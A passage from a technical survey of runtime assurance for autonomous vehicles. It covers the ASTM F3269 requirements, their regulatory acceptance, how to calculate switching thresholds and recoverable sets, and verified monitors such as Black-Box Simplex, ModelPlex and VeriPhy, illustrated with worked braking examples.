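The monitor, switch, fallback and input manager must reach the level of assurance that a safety assessment calls for. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is the level the advanced controller would otherwise have needed, so if it would have needed Level A, these components do too. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations meant to inform the FAA, also want the protection to be at least as well assured as the system it protects. But they hold that runtime assurance does not remove any obligation to assure the advanced controller, whereas ASTM offers it as a possible alternative to assuring that controller during design. The difference matters most for neural networks, because an obligation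 that nobody knows how to meet would keep them out of the aircraft however good the fallback was. ASTM's position seems more practical, provided that designers follow its advice not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

Designers must also measure and allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. ASTM's 2017 edition divided the total delay into the time to process the sensor data, the time for the monitor to decide, the time for the fallback to start acting and the time for the aircraft to respond. The next section uses this total to calculate how early the monitor must trigger.

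Changing controllers must not cause harmful transients. If the advanced controller is holding the nose up when the fallback takes over and commands it down, the sudden change could overstress the airframe or upset the aircraft. The switch must pass on commands from exactly one source at all times, because averaging a left-turn command with a right-turn command may steer the aircraft straight into the obstacle that both turns would have avoided.

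Finally, designers must calculate the coverage and ensure that the system operates only within it.

ASTM F3269 recommends, but does not require, that designers state an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification for the whole aircraft. A drone whose monitor took over needlessly on every flight could therefore satisfy every mandatory clause, although its owner would probably remove the system. The designers of Auto GCAS gave false alarms much more weight, ranking "do not impede" above avoiding the ground. ASTM may have chosen the weaker wording because its requirements have to be detailed enough for an inspector to determine compliance, and no single rate would suit both a fighter and a delivery drone.

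The list of requirements also includes a recommendation, that the fallback "should" inform the monitor when it cannot provide a command. It is surprising that this is not a requirement, because the guarantee depends on the fallback being available. However, other clauses require the fallback's output to be ready when the monitor selects it, and require designers to detect and handle component failures, so anyone who ignored the recommendation would still have to solve the problem another way.

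### What the authorities accept

In 2017 ASTM expected companies to use F3269 as a "means of compliance", a method that a regulator accepts for showing that an aircraft meets the rules. The 2021 edition drops that phrase from its scope and says only that the standard should provide a way to accept functions that are difficult to certify by traditional methods.

FAA staff helped to write the revision, but the agency does not appear to have given it general approval. FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which takes effect on 18 November 2026, lists the ASTM standards that the agency accepts for small aeroplanes, and F3269 is not among them. This is weak evidence about drones, because the list is for traditional aeroplanes and the FAA warns that novel designs need separate evaluation. A company can also ask the FAA to accept an unlisted method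 for a particular aircraft. For now, a designer who follows F3269 has to persuade the regulator that this is enough.

In Europe, the safety requirements for many drone flights depend on a risk assessment of each mission. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that runtime assurance can reduce the assessed risk by enforcing limits on such things as speed, altitude and area.

Standards for learned components are less settled. Engineers can already treat a neural network as F3269's complex function, as Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes. This limits the damage the network can do but doesn't establish whether it performs well. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidelines for machine learning itself. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) notes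 that these guidelines contain numerous assurance objectives, and aims to help meet them for a network that steers a drone along a runway. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint process standard for airborne AI, which *GURU* (November 2026) describes as still in development. *GURU* also argues that the European and American frameworks are converging on a design in which an independent monitor checks the learned component and a person supervises, but acknowledges that the frameworks do not form a single certification regime.

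### How the standard deals with an enemy

No mandatory clause in F3269 addresses deliberate deception. In the main text, the word "security" appears only in the list of keywords.

The clauses on input data come closest. The input manager must "condition" data from unassured sources, which means rejecting or marking values that are impossible or badly formed. ASTM's example is a magnetometer, a sensor that works as a compass. Its heading should lie between 0 and 360 degrees, so the input manager should mark a reading of 5,000 as invalid. This check catches a broken sensor or a corrupted message, but it would miss an enemy who tries to turn the aircraft by sending a false heading of 120 degrees, because that value is within the valid range.

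The input manager must also check all data for "dynamic consistency" by comparing independent measurements with a model of how the vehicle behaves. This check is more useful against deception. For example, it could catch a satellite receiver showing the aircraft moving sideways at 100 knots while the motion sensors detect no acceleration. But the standard does not specify how large a discrepancy the check must catch, or require engineers to test it against an attacker who knows how it works. An attacker might shift the reported position slowly enough for each reading to agree with the last, or falsify both measurements at once.

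Engineers demonstrate compliance with the tests they think of, and nothing in F3269 would prompt them to include an attacker. Several clauses arguably still apply whatever the cause of the trouble. One requires the monitor to detect behaviour that indicates the vehicle will leave the safe set, and it makes no exception for attackers, so read literally it covers deception.

ASTM F3269 excludes operation outside the coverage from its scope, which is reasonable, since nobody can promise protection where no assured monitor or fallback exists. But the vehicle needs measurements to determine whether it is inside the coverage. In the earlier example, an enemy who makes an airspeed of 270 knots read as 240 has taken the aeroplane out of its coverage without the monitor detecting that the guarantee has lapsed.

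The usual reply is that security belongs in other standards. ASTM's F3532 covers protecting aircraft systems from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", and the FAA accepts it without changes for small aeroplanes. DO-326A, from the aviation standards body RTCA, covers security in aircraft certification. This division makes sense because an attack can affect much more of an aircraft than its runtime assurance. F3269 also leaves software assurance and safety assessment to specialised documents, but it lists those documents as references and lists no security standard, so a designer could follow every reference without being directed to one.

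The standards might also miss some deceptions. A forged satellite signal is plausibly an unauthorised electronic interaction, but a printed patch that fools a camera is not electronic. Brat and Pai include security among the properties of trustworthy runtime assurance, and define it as freedom from improper alterations, availability, and no unauthorised disclosure of information. But an enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals need not alter the monitor, shut it down or learn anything from it, so a system could have all three properties and still be deceived.

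Under F3269, designers write their requirements into the specification for the whole aircraft and then test the aircraft against it, so they can address this by adding a requirement about deception. For example, they could require the monitor to detect, within two seconds, any false signal that moves the estimated position by more than 50 metres, and then set the trigger threshold to allow for that error and delay. If no monitor can meet the requirement, the coverage excludes any place where an enemy could broadcast such signals. For a military drone, that may exclude most places its operators want to send it.

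## Working out when to switch to the fallback

ASTM F3269 requires a trigger threshold but leaves designers to calculate it. The right threshold depends on how the vehicle moves, what the fallback can do and how long the whole system takes to react.

### A precise definition of the recoverable set

Let x be the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed. Let f(x, u, w) be its state one time step later if it receives the command u and meets the disturbance w, such as a gust. Let β(x) be the command that the fallback would give in state x. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states with two properties:

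- Every state in R is safe.
- If x is in R, then f(x, β(x), w) is also in R for every disturbance w within the stated bound.

Because of the second property, the protection lasts indefinitely. If the fallback takes over in R, the vehicle is still in R one step later, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues give the same definition without the disturbance. They call a command recoverable if it keeps the vehicle in R for the next time step, and the monitor blocks any command that is not.

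The recoverable set R depends on the fallback as well as on the vehicle. A car whose fallback can only brake has a smaller recoverable set than the same car with a fallback that can also swerve.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry. The fallback can brake at up to 5 m/s², and the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Up to 0.3 seconds can pass between a check by the monitor and the brakes taking hold, including the wait for the next check. ASTM F3269 requires designers to measure this total delay.

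The vehicle is in the safe set until it touches the lorry. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next 0.3 seconds would trigger braking about 6 metres from the lorry, and the vehicle would hit it at full speed just as the brakes took effect.

Stopping from speed v with deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so at 20 m/s the edge of the recoverable set is 40 metres from the obstacle. Even 40 metres is too late for the monitor to act, because the advanced controller might accelerate as hard as it can during the delay:

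distance covered = 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 m

speed reached = 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 m/s

braking distance = 20.6² / (2 × 5) = 42.44 m

The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is 48.5 metres away. Leaving out the acceleration would give 46 metres, and in the worst case the vehicle would then hit the lorry at about 5 m/s.

If a disturbance, such as a wet patch of road, can cancel 1 m/s² of the braking, the braking distance becomes 20.6² / (2 × 4) = 53.05 metres, and the monitor must switch at **59.1 metres**. Losing a fifth of the braking adds more to the threshold than the delay does. The monitor must switch more than 10 metres earlier on every approach, even when the road is dry.

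Both distances assume that the obstacle stays where it is. One that moves with intent requires a different calculation.

### Lyapunov functions

A vehicle braking in a straight line has a simple formula for its recoverable set, but most vehicles do not. One common substitute is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number that never rises while the fallback is in control. Similarly, a marble released from rest in a bowl never climbs above its starting height, because friction drains its energy. Designers look for a value of the function below which every state is safe, and all of those states are then recoverable.

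For example, suppose that a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let y be its offset from the centre in metres and s its sideways speed in metres per second. The fallback steers so that the sideways acceleration is −y − s, which pulls the vehicle towards the centre and damps its motion. Take

V = y² + s²

The rate of change of V is 2ys + 2s(−y − s), which simplifies to −2s², so it is never positive. If V is at most 1 when the fallback takes over, it stays at most 1, so the vehicle cannot drift more than 1 metre from the centre. The monitor only has to add two squares and compare the result with 1 minus a margin for the delay.

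This check is fast, but it rejects some recoverable states. A vehicle 0.9 metres left of centre and drifting back towards it at 0.6 m/s is in no danger, but V is 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17, so the monitor would already have switched. V is the same whether the vehicle is moving towards the centre or away from it, so the circle doesn't distinguish the safer motion from the more dangerous one.

Realistic models have more variables, so the circle becomes an ellipsoid in many dimensions. If the model is linear and the safety limits are flat boundaries, such as a maximum angle, a computer can search for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside them.

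### Reachability

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in by a certain time, whatever the advanced controller and the disturbances do. In the braking example, the advanced controller can brake at up to 5 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After 0.3 seconds the vehicle has covered between 5.78 and 6.09 metres, and its speed is between 18.5 and 20.6 m/s. If all these states are in the recoverable set, the advanced controller can keep control until the next check. The threshold of 48.5 metres comes from the worst of these states. The SOTER monitor that Desai and colleagues built for their drone uses the same kind of prediction.

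Designers can also use reachability to find the recoverable set itself. They choose a block of starting states, compute where the fallback could take the vehicle from any of them, and keep the block if every path is safe. The resulting set can include lopsided regions that an ellipsoid misses, such as states in which the vehicle is drifting back to the centre of its lane.

Errors accumulate with each step of the calculation. The possible positions of a turning vehicle form a curved shape, which the program has to enclose in something simpler, such as a box, that includes some states the vehicle cannot reach. The next step starts from the whole box, so it needs an even larger one to enclose the result. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It never makes an unsafe state look safe, but it can make the monitor switch unnecessarily. More accurate shapes reduce the error but take longer to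 compute, and Jäger and colleagues note that engineers usually have to do accurate calculations for nonlinear vehicles before the vehicle sets off.

Phan and colleagues describe two options that require less computation. If the model has no uncertainty, the monitor can simulate one time step and check whether the vehicle is still in the recoverable set. Alternatively, designers can shrink the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state could move in one step, and switch whenever the vehicle leaves the smaller set.

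### Checking a stored plan: Black-Box Simplex

The methods so far rely on a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. For nonlinear vehicles there is no direct way to construct one, as Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, point out. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control.) Their method, which they first published in Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, lets the fallback be unverified too. At each time step:

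1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and then takes the vehicle somewhere safe.
3. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict what would happen if it followed the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the vehicle carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the vehicle carries out the next command of the plan that the monitor stored earlier.

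A plan counts as safe only if it ends with something the vehicle can do forever, such as standing still or flying in a circle. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, which proves that the vehicle always has one to follow.

The vehicle approaching the lorry could plan to obey the advanced controller for 0.3 seconds and then brake to a stop. If the advanced controller proposes holding speed, this plan is safe down to 46 metres. A monitor that doesn't check the proposed command has to assume full acceleration and switch at 48.5 metres. The method gains much more if the fallback proposes a swerve, because the monitor can approve it even if no one has proved in advance that swerving works.

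A monitor that rejected every plan would keep the system safe, but the advanced controller would never run. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. If the advanced controller's commands are always recoverable, and the fallback and the monitor never miss a safe plan, the advanced controller stays in control throughout.

With this method, engineers no longer have to verify the fallback in every state the vehicle might reach. However, the monitor now contains a full simulator of the vehicle, which they have to verify because the guarantee depends on its accuracy.

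#### Groups of F-16s

Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle, 70,000 or 90,000 feet across, and all flew towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller steered each aircraft to the opposite side, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The fallback used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a compressed version of a table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Most analysis of the system had covered encounters between only two aircraft, so the fallback should not be trusted when many aircraft meet.

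| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 7 | 277 feet | Above the required distance in each of three tests (500, 1,000 and 1,500 feet) |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The required separation was 1,500 feet in all the tests except two of those with seven aircraft. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them pass each other at close to the 1,500-foot limit. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

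These results show that a monitor can safely use two unsafe controllers, but not that the method is ready for real aircraft. A single monitor approved a joint plan for the whole group, and it made its predictions with the same model that simulated the aircraft. Allowing for wind or sensor error would require reachability analysis instead of a simple simulation. Sheikhi and colleagues ran this analysis for seven simple robots in about 2 milliseconds, but they consider it currently intractable for large nonlinear systems, and the fifteen F-16s have 240 variables in total.

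Computing time also limits how far ahead the monitor can predict. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could predict only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If the monitor ran out of time, the aircraft would be safe because they would follow the stored plan, but they might never get across the circle.

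### Handing control back

In the original Simplex designs, once the fallback took over, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Most later systems return control automatically, so they need a rule for when it is safe to switch back.

Using the trigger threshold in both directions is safe, but it can cause rapid switching between the controllers, which engineers call **chattering**. Suppose the vehicle approaching the lorry held its speed during the 0.3-second delay and began to brake 42.5 metres away, slightly better placed than in the worst case. When it has slowed to 5.7 m/s, it has 5.8 metres left, which is also the threshold for that speed. A moment later the monitor would let the advanced controller resume. If the advanced controller speeds up again, the monitor soon takes over again, and the vehicle lurches towards the lorry. Chattering wears out motors and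 brakes, and alternating between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable by itself.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, their monitor switches to the fallback if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, and returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For other systems, they simulate the advanced controller for some time ahead and return control only if it would not trigger another switch. This usually allows an earlier return than the rule in SOTER, which has to cover every command the advanced controller might give.

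A stricter condition doesn't always help if the advanced controller keeps steering toward the same danger. Sheikhi and colleagues sent groups of robots across a circle and found that crowded groups could repeatedly retreat and try again without making progress. With thirteen robots, none reached its target, because the monitor sent every robot back to the stored plan whenever any two were in danger. When the researchers changed the monitor to send robots back one at a time until the combined plan was safe, about 94% of the robots arrived. With sixteen robots, 59% did.

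#### Training the advanced controller on its mistakes

An advanced controller that regains control unchanged is likely to repeat its mistake. In the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues, the advanced controller is a neural network that keeps learning while the fallback is in control. The network proposes commands that the vehicle does not carry out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

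The researchers ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback had to take over in 456 of the runs. They then tested the unprotected network on the same 1,000 starting points before and after this extra training. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to that layout.

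The penalty was essential. In a separate experiment with an inverted pendulum, the researchers trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command, so that the networks learned only from good examples. In testing, these networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while networks that had been penalized for their bad commands issued none. The safety guarantee holds in both cases, but a learning controller that is corrected without a penalty may come to depend on the correction.

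### When damage changes the vehicle

The threshold of 48.5 metres is correct only if the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². If damage has reduced this to 4 m/s², a vehicle that switches at 48.5 metres can hit the lorry at about 9 m/s, even though its monitor calculated all along that it could stop.

RSimplex, Wang and colleagues' version of Simplex for physical failures, adds a second monitor to look for changes in the vehicle. It uses the model to predict how the vehicle should have moved, given the commands it received, and compares this with how it did move. Any difference must come from a disturbance or from a change in the vehicle. The comparison still works when the advanced controller malfunctions and sends bad commands.

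The fallback takes over if the difference is too large, or if the vehicle is about to leave the recoverable set. The fallback also uses the difference to adjust its commands and cancel most of the effect of the damage. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged vehicle's state then stays within a distance ε of the state an ideal, undamaged vehicle would have. Designers can therefore calculate a Lyapunov ellipsoid for the ideal vehicle and shrink it by ε. If the fallback takes over inside the smaller ellipsoid, the vehicle may leave it but will stay inside the original one.

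In 99.9% of 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, the second monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds. It missed a failure that made the aircraft oscillate very rapidly, because the filter that smooths the estimate also removed the oscillation. The ordinary check on the recoverable set would still catch such a failure, but later.

The proof requires a known limit on how much the damage can change the vehicle's motion. It also excludes failures of sensors and of actuators, the parts that carry out commands. Weak brakes are an actuator failure, and they would be hard to detect this way because they affect the motion only when the vehicle is braking. By the time the monitor detected the difference, the vehicle would be closer to the lorry than the 59.1 metres it needed. The designers could have the vehicle test its brakes earlier in the journey, or they could always use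 59.1 metres.

Like the ordinary monitor, the second one would also miss the damage if an enemy made the measured motion agree with the model.

### Enlarging the recoverable set during operation

Allowing for damage, disturbances and calculation errors makes the recoverable set smaller. Adding fallbacks can enlarge it, because the vehicle is recoverable if any one of them could save it. The recoverable set is then the union of the fallbacks' sets. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in simulation with three fallbacks, and more recent work enlarges the set while the vehicle is operating.

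*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a recoverable set verified in advance and extends it when needed. If the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the set, the fallback takes over. The system then analyses whether the fallback could have recovered from the state the command would have led to. If so, it adds that state, and every state the fallback would pass through from there, to the recoverable set, so the fallback does not take over the next time. If not, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would bring the vehicle back into the known set, and adds this to the fallback as a patch. Each gap in the original analysis therefore causes one unnecessary switch instead of many. However, the fallback and its recoverable set then differ from those that engineers examined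 before the vehicle entered service, so a regulator would also have to trust the program that changes them.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) do the lengthy calculations before the robot drives. The robot must stay within 1 metre of a path, and a fallback that can recover on a left-hand bend may fail on a right-hand one, so they use reachability to compute a separate recoverable set for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the sets for that curvature. It also chooses between two fallbacks, a slow one with a larger recoverable set and a fast one that returns to the path sooner.

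They tested this in simulation by reversing the advanced controller's steering for three seconds, in 1,000 runs for each arrangement. With both fallbacks available, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path when the monitor switched, compared with 0.406 metres for the slow fallback alone and 0.392 for the fast one. A larger distance is better here because it means the advanced controller had more room. The robot never went more than 1 metre from the path. The gain over the fast fallback is about 12%, but the comparison with the slow one is less clear because those runs were at a lower speed.

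On the real robot, the monitor had to look much further ahead than the theory required. According to the model, predicting one control period of 0.05 seconds was enough. The table gives the furthest that the robot strayed from the path on three circular tracks:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Slow fallback | Fast fallback | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
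| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The longer prediction made up for effects the model left out, such as wheel slip and motor response time. At 0.5 seconds, each fallback kept the robot within 1 metre when used alone, but the combination broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. Any method that enlarges the recoverable set carries this risk, because some of the caution it removes may have been protecting the vehicle from errors in the model.

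The researchers then set the prediction time to 0.6 seconds and let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot round an urban test track. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary prediction time by experiment, so their proof does not cover it. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in the advance calculations, which would let engineers derive the margin instead of tuning it.

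## Deriving monitors from safety proofs

The robot that Jäger and colleagues tested strayed from its path because their model left out wheel slip and motor delay. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, a safety proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

Even detailed models are imperfect, and it is harder to prove anything about them. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) keeps the model simple and checks, while the vehicle is moving, whether the vehicle still behaves as the model predicts. The proof applies as long as it does, and the fallback takes over when it doesn't. The second monitor in RSimplex makes a similar comparison, but its designers had to decide what to compare. ModelPlex derives the checks from the verified model, so engineers cannot forget to check something that the proof relied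 on.

### Describing a vehicle as a hybrid program

A hybrid program describes both a vehicle's software, which makes decisions at separate moments, and its motion, which is continuous. Let d be the distance to the parked lorry in the earlier braking example, v the speed, a the acceleration and t the time since the last decision. The hybrid program has two parts that repeat:

control = (?d ≥ C; a := ∗; ?−b ≤ a ≤ A) ∪ (a := −b)

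motion = t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0, t ≤ ε}

The symbol ∪ separates the controller's two options. The first is allowed only if the distance is at least some threshold C, which the question mark indicates is a test. The controller can then pick any acceleration (a := ∗), but a second test limits the pick to between −b (full braking) and A (full acceleration). The second option, which is always allowed, is full braking. The differential equations in the second part describe how distance and speed change for up to ε seconds, until the next decision takes effect.

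The program does not specify how the controller picks an acceleration, so a proof about it covers every controller that respects the limits.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for making and proving statements about such programs. For a program α and a property P, [α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. The safety requirement for the vehicle is

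d ≥ v²/(2b) → [(control; motion)∗] d ≥ 0

In words, if the vehicle starts with enough room to stop, then however many times the loop repeats, it does not hit the lorry.

### How large the threshold must be

The requirement is true only if C is large enough. The proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the vehicle has room to stop, d ≥ v²/(2b). Full braking preserves it because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate.

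The worst alternative is full acceleration for the whole interval ε. The vehicle then covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. To preserve the invariant, C must be at least the distance covered plus the new stopping distance:

C = εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

Expanding the square and collecting terms gives

C = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With v = 20, b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.3, this is 40 + 1.4 × 6.09 = 48.5 metres, the same threshold as before. The formula gives the threshold for every speed, and a theorem prover can check it.

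### From a proved model to a check on two measurements

The simplest monitor would check the safety requirement itself, d ≥ 0, but by the time this fails the vehicle has hit the lorry. Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking the invariant would also be too late, because the proof does not cover a vehicle that no longer has room to stop. Neither check would test whether the brakes work as the model assumes.

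ModelPlex instead compares two successive measurements. Let x stand for all the values in the first measurement and x⁺ for those in the second. The pair fits the model if

⟨(control; motion)∗⟩ (x = x⁺)

which means that at least one run of the model leads from the first measurement to the second. A vehicle could not evaluate this directly in the time available, because the formula contains a loop, a free choice and differential equations. So before the vehicle is built, a theorem prover called KeYmaera X tries to prove the formula for every possible pair. The attempt has to fail, since many pairs do not fit. But along the way the prover removes the loop, makes the choices explicit and solves the differential equations, until only some arithmetic conditions remain that it cannot prove. Those conditions become the monitor, and the vehicle checks them with measured numbers. For the braking vehicle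 they are:

- v⁺ = v + at⁺
- d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a(t⁺)²/2
- v and v⁺ are at least 0, and t⁺ is between 0 and ε
- either a = −b, or d ≥ C and −b ≤ a ≤ A

By the correctness theorem, the vehicle is safe at the latest measurement if the model has a safety proof, the vehicle started in a state that the proof allows, and every successive pair of measurements so far has passed. The theorem does not cover the moments between measurements, when the real vehicle could depart from the model and return. To cover those, engineers need a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model.

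The method is practical for models of moderate size. In four case studies (a water tank, cruise control, a ground robot and a speed limiter), KeYmaera X took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds to generate the conditions on the controller's commands. These conditions contained 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a small processor can evaluate in a tiny fraction of a control cycle.

### Model, controller and prediction monitors

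Mitsch and Platzer generate three kinds of monitor, which run at different points in the control cycle.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | When new measurements arrive | Whether the model can explain the change since the last measurements |
| Controller monitor | After the advanced controller picks a command, before the vehicle carries it out | Whether the verified model allows that command |
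| Prediction monitor | At the same point as the controller monitor | Whether the command stays safe until the next cycle if the motion deviates from the model by up to a stated amount |

For the braking vehicle, the controller monitor is the last condition in the list above. At 48 metres and 20 m/s, it rejects every command except full braking.

A simulated water tank showed why a controller monitor is not enough. The controller adjusted the flow every two seconds and had to keep the level below a maximum. At 4 seconds it chose an inflow that could have overfilled the tank, and the controller monitor replaced the command before it took effect. At 12 seconds the controller chose a safe flow, but an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 began. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was correct. The model monitor detected it when the next measurement arrived at 14 seconds,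 and the fallback drained the tank. Mitsch and Platzer note that the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to act in time.

### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose the braking vehicle is 48 metres from the lorry, travelling at 20 m/s, and has just begun to brake fully. The model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s². The table shows the next measurement, 0.3 seconds later, for sound brakes and for brakes that deliver only 4 m/s².

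| Measurement | Speed | Distance to lorry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 m/s | 48.00 m |
| Second, sound brakes | 18.5 m/s | 42.23 m |
| Second, weak brakes | 18.8 m/s | 42.18 m |

With sound brakes, the pair satisfies every condition and the monitor passes it. With weak brakes, the speed is 0.3 m/s higher than the model allows, so the model monitor reports a violation at the first opportunity. But the vehicle now needs 44.2 metres to stop from 18.8 m/s and has only 42.2, so it will hit the lorry at 4 m/s. It was already too late to stop at 48 metres, because stopping from 20 m/s with those brakes takes 50 metres.

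A later paper by Mitsch and Platzer, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), shows why some violations are easier to handle than others. It proves that the fallback can always recover from a forbidden command, because the vehicle has not yet carried it out. For a departure from the model, it proves that the fallback preserves safety if it takes over at the last measurement that still fitted the model. But the monitor detects the departure only at the next measurement, when it is too late to take over at the earlier one. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Abate, Feron and Coogan, describes the same difficulty with a different kind of monitor. By the time that monitor detects a coming violation, the machine may have no way left to prevent it.

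The prediction monitor is meant to close this gap, but it checks only one cycle ahead. If it allows for a deviation of 1 m/s², it accepts full braking at 48 metres, because after 0.3 seconds of weak braking the vehicle would still have 42.2 metres, and the model's brakes need only 35.3 metres to stop from 18.8 m/s. The monitor therefore protects against a brief deviation but not against brakes that stay weak. Designers still need the 59.1-metre threshold from the previous section to handle persistently weak brakes.

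### Allowing for uncertain sensors

On a real vehicle, sensor errors would violate the model monitor's exact equations almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore put the expected errors into the model before proving it safe. In their water tank example, the measured level may differ from the true level by up to a stated amount, the flow may differ from the command, and the clock may drift. The controller must then leave a larger margin, but the monitor accepts any pair of measurements that some combination of permitted errors could explain.

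The 2018 paper develops this for systems whose state is only partly observable. Wheel slip is a typical case. The commanded acceleration is known, but the vehicle cannot directly measure the acceleration its wheels delivered, so the monitor has to infer it from changes in other quantities, such as speed.

Tolerating measurement error makes real faults harder to detect. Suppose each speed reading on the braking vehicle may be wrong by 0.2 m/s. With sound brakes, the measured drop in speed over 0.3 seconds could be anything from 1.1 to 1.9 m/s. Weak brakes produce a true drop of 1.2 m/s, so they will often pass the check. Readings taken 1.5 seconds apart would easily separate the two cases, because the expected drops are 7.5 and 6 m/s, but by then the vehicle would be 22.5 metres from the lorry.

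### Compiling the monitor: VeriPhy

ModelPlex produces conditions as formulas about real numbers, which someone still has to translate into a program. A rounding error or a compiler bug at this stage could mean that the proof no longer applies to the program. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automates this translation and proves it correct, from the model down to the machine code.

VeriPhy stores each number as an interval whose bounds a 32-bit processor can represent exactly, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the controller's command does not definitely pass, the program uses the fallback. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code. Because the work spans three theorem provers, the researchers also wrote a program that rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs independently.

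Engineers still have to trust the core code of the provers, which is about 12,000 lines for two of them. They also have to trust that the advanced controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. The proof assumes that the sensor software returns true values, so false readings that fit the model would pass every check.

The researchers tested VeriPhy on a small wheeled robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle. The robot had a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of about 0.2 seconds. Because it could stop almost at once, the controller condition only required its distance from the obstacle to be at least the top speed multiplied by the longest delay, or about 5.5 cm. They gave it a faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.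 However, the laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and a proof about the software does not cover the obstacles it missed.

In simulation, the monitor also reported large sensor disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback then kept the robot safe, but in a graph caption they describe these runs as ending in collisions caused by the environment. VeriPhy provides no safety guarantee in such cases. When the measurements stop fitting the model, the program leaves its control loop and runs unverified recovery code.

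To avoid false alarms, VeriPhy checks the robot's motion less strictly than the original ModelPlex conditions would. It requires only the property that the safety proof needs, rather than the exact position that the model predicts. This is sensible for a slow robot, but it can delay fault detection. The equivalent check for the braking vehicle would be whether it still appears to have room to stop, d ≥ v²/(2b). With weak brakes, the vehicle in the table would pass this check until it was 8 metres from the lorry and still moving at 8.9 m/s.

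According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page by one of VeriPhy's developers, later work covers waypoint-following ground robots and a wider range of models.

### NASA's framework

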